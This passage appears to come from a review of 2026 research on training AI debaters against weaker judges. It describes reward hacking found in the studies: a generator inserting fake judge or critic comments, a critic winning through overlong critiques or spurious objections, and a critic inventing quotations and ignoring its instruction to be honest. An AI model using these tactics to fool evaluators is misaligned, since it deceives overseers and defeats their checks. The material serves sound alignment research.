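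They also trained the judge so that its stated probabilities matched how often it was right. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers explained that the model judge in an earlier study had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy too easy to exploit. With the trained judge, accuracy still rose significantly as the debaters became better at winning, but no form of consultancy showed a significant improvement.

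Learning to win therefore made these debates more informative. But the debaters could support their arguments with quotations from the story, and one of them always defended the right answer. A model that writes its own answer to a problem may have no decisive passage to quote, and its training can also change which answers it gives.

### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters without private evidence or assigned answers. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards. Each debate had four steps:

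1. The generator, Alice, reads a difficult mathematics problem, reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. The critic, Bob, reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique.
3. A judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is *r*, the share of the eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*.

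If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The two amounts always add up to 1, so the reward is *constant-sum* and gives the players the same incentives as a zero-sum game. The full reward also penalised bad formatting and overlong critiques.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles and learned from both. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The debating model started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

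For comparison, the researchers trained Alice with the same judge but without Bob. In another run, they rewarded her for matching the answer key, to approximate an upper limit on what the other methods could achieve. In debate and the one-player baseline, they used the key only to measure the results.

### Measuring whether the judge is being fooled

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC. Let *TP* be the number of right answers the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the right answers it rejects. Then

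MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. An invented example with 100 solutions, 70 of them right, shows why it is useful:

| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
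| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| MCC | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Alice's reward has risen by more than a third, although the solutions are no better than before. The judge's accuracy falls only slightly because most solutions are right and it now accepts nearly everything. The MCC falls much further because the judge's verdicts now barely separate right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking. The MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers.

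### What debate added

In the one-player baseline, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and her accuracy peaked and then fell too. She began to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob, in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

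With Bob present, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice did not develop the same tricks, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed. These are the highest accuracies on problems outside the training set:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| One player, rewarded by the judge | 72.63% |
| Debate, rewarded by the judge | 74.74% |
| One player, rewarded by the answer key | 77.30% |

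Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

This percentage is very uncertain because both differences are small. The share would be 23% using the lower end of the 95% interval for debate (73.69%), or 66% using the lower end for the answer key instead (75.85%). Only one training run used the key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

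They consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, because a developer who needs a judge has no answer key. Such a developer sees only Alice's reward, which in one-player training keeps rising after her accuracy has started to fall, and so cannot tell when to stop. An answer key would let the developer stop that training at its peak and give up only the two points. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, so stopping late did little harm.

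Slower training may account for some of this stability. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the model, to a quarter of its usual value, and used only half of each batch to train Alice to write solutions. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seed, so the main comparison does not separate the effects of having a critic and learning more slowly. Slower learning does not fully explain the result, because debate also reached a higher peak. Comparisons of Alice and Bob from different stages of training suggested that both had stopped improving by about 40% of the way through, and accuracy held steady after that.

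Adding an opponent worked better than two other ways of helping the judge. In one, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and picked the better. Alice learned to fool the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. This differs from the hidden-story debates, where most of the benefit came from letting the judge compare two cases, although here the two solutions could give the same answer. The other method, requiring Alice to write in short numbered steps, also did worse than the baseline.

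Fooling the judge carried over well to new problems. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, training with the answer key produced much larger gains on those problems than on new ones. Gains from training with the judge's rewards carried over better. The researchers suggest that this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. This supports the sceptics' concern, since a model could learn from a few exploitable problems a habit that works on many others.

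### Why the critiques needed a word limit

Debate gave these results only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary experiments without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them. All three kept the game balanced, though at 150 words Bob's critiques became more aggressive and he occasionally dominated.

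Bob gains whenever the judge rejects Alice's answer, even if it is right. If he can win whether or not she is right, Alice gets almost no reward for any answer, so she no longer learns to solve problems from her reward. A word limit keeps Bob from winning through length rather than good arguments, but it also keeps him from fully explaining a subtle error, even when that would help the judge.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and protocols, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the debaters. They thereby accept much of the sceptics' case. The experiment shows that a suitable restriction can limit judge hacking on one type of task, but not that the same restriction will work with other judges or more persuasive debaters.

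Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) that, like their own, trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. According to Kenton and colleagues, the starting model could already solve and judge most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and stronger models, and think their conditions were more realistic. But their own unrestricted critic went wrong in a similar way, so the difference in models and problems may not fully explain the different results.

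The generator improved even while the critic was fooling the judge, which is possible if the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. For example, if a judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones after hearing the critic, a right answer is still four times as likely to be accepted, so training rewards the generator for solving the problem. Developers who want only better solutions might be satisfied with this, but a supervisor who relied on the verdicts would reject 80% of the right answers.

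### What the critic learned

In most of the debates, Bob, the critic, was instructed to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end his reward had overridden the instruction to be honest. He rarely conceded, and he behaved the same way when he was instead told simply to argue against Alice. In some critiques he identified real gaps in her reasoning, while in others he quibbled about the wording of the problem.

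Rewards could also override instructions to be dishonest. When a prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, her accuracy started much lower but recovered during training to about the usual peak. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because the dishonesty came from a prompt rather than from earlier training.

To test whether Bob could have been a better critic, they trained him separately, using the answer key and solutions from a frozen Alice. When they rewarded him for classifying her answers as right or wrong, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob could recognise a wrong answer but had difficulty convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too slow to change its verdict.

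A still weaker judge made these problems worse. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, Bob relied mainly on bluffing. He invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply to the critique made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought her accuracy close to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. But her replies were also aggressive, and the extra turn did not make either debater's arguments more honest.

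### Whether the critic needs training

The case for training debaters against each other depends on whether improving the critic makes a difference. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment tested this without training a model. They generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. They then had a weaker model score the debates and selected the solutions or critiques that won most often, as Khan and colleagues had done to make debaters more persuasive.

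They could adjust the pressure on each side separately. Suppose they rank *N* solutions by score, with the best at rank *N*, then draw *n* at random, allowing repeats, and keep the best one drawn. The solution at rank *k* is the one they keep with probability

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

A single draw from 50 solutions has a 10% chance of picking one of the top five. With ten draws, the chance of picking at least one of them is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

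The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. When the judge saw only solutions, stronger selection raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On programming, stronger selection raised the proposer's win rate but lowered the proposer's accuracy, which suggests that it favored solutions that fooled the judge. Adding a critic reduced this problem on the programming and proof questions.

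An ordinary critique from a prompted model provided most of the benefit, and selecting the best critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy. Adding a reply from the proposer helped on programming and the puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs, and selecting the best replies again added little.

If this holds under training, developers could use a frozen critic and avoid teaching it to mislead the judge. But in preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic. They concluded that the critic had to learn alongside the model it was criticizing.

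The two results are hard to compare. Selection can only choose among arguments a model already writes, while training can teach it new habits that work across many questions. A generator in training may learn to get past a fixed critic. Gould and colleagues' judge also gave its verdict in a single token, without reasoning. Their debaters had no private reasoning, so a critic would sometimes list several supposed flaws before finding a real one. They regard their evidence on training the critic as inconclusive because they had few questions and a lot of sampling noise.

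These three 2026 studies used tasks whose answers researchers could check. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that much of what developers want from a model is less clear-cut. A coding agent, for example, should write code that people can maintain and that passes its tests. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on such tasks. Developers would also have no answer key for calculating the MCC. They would notice a critic that won every debate, but they might not be able to tell a critic that only sometimes misled the judge from one that found real mistakes.
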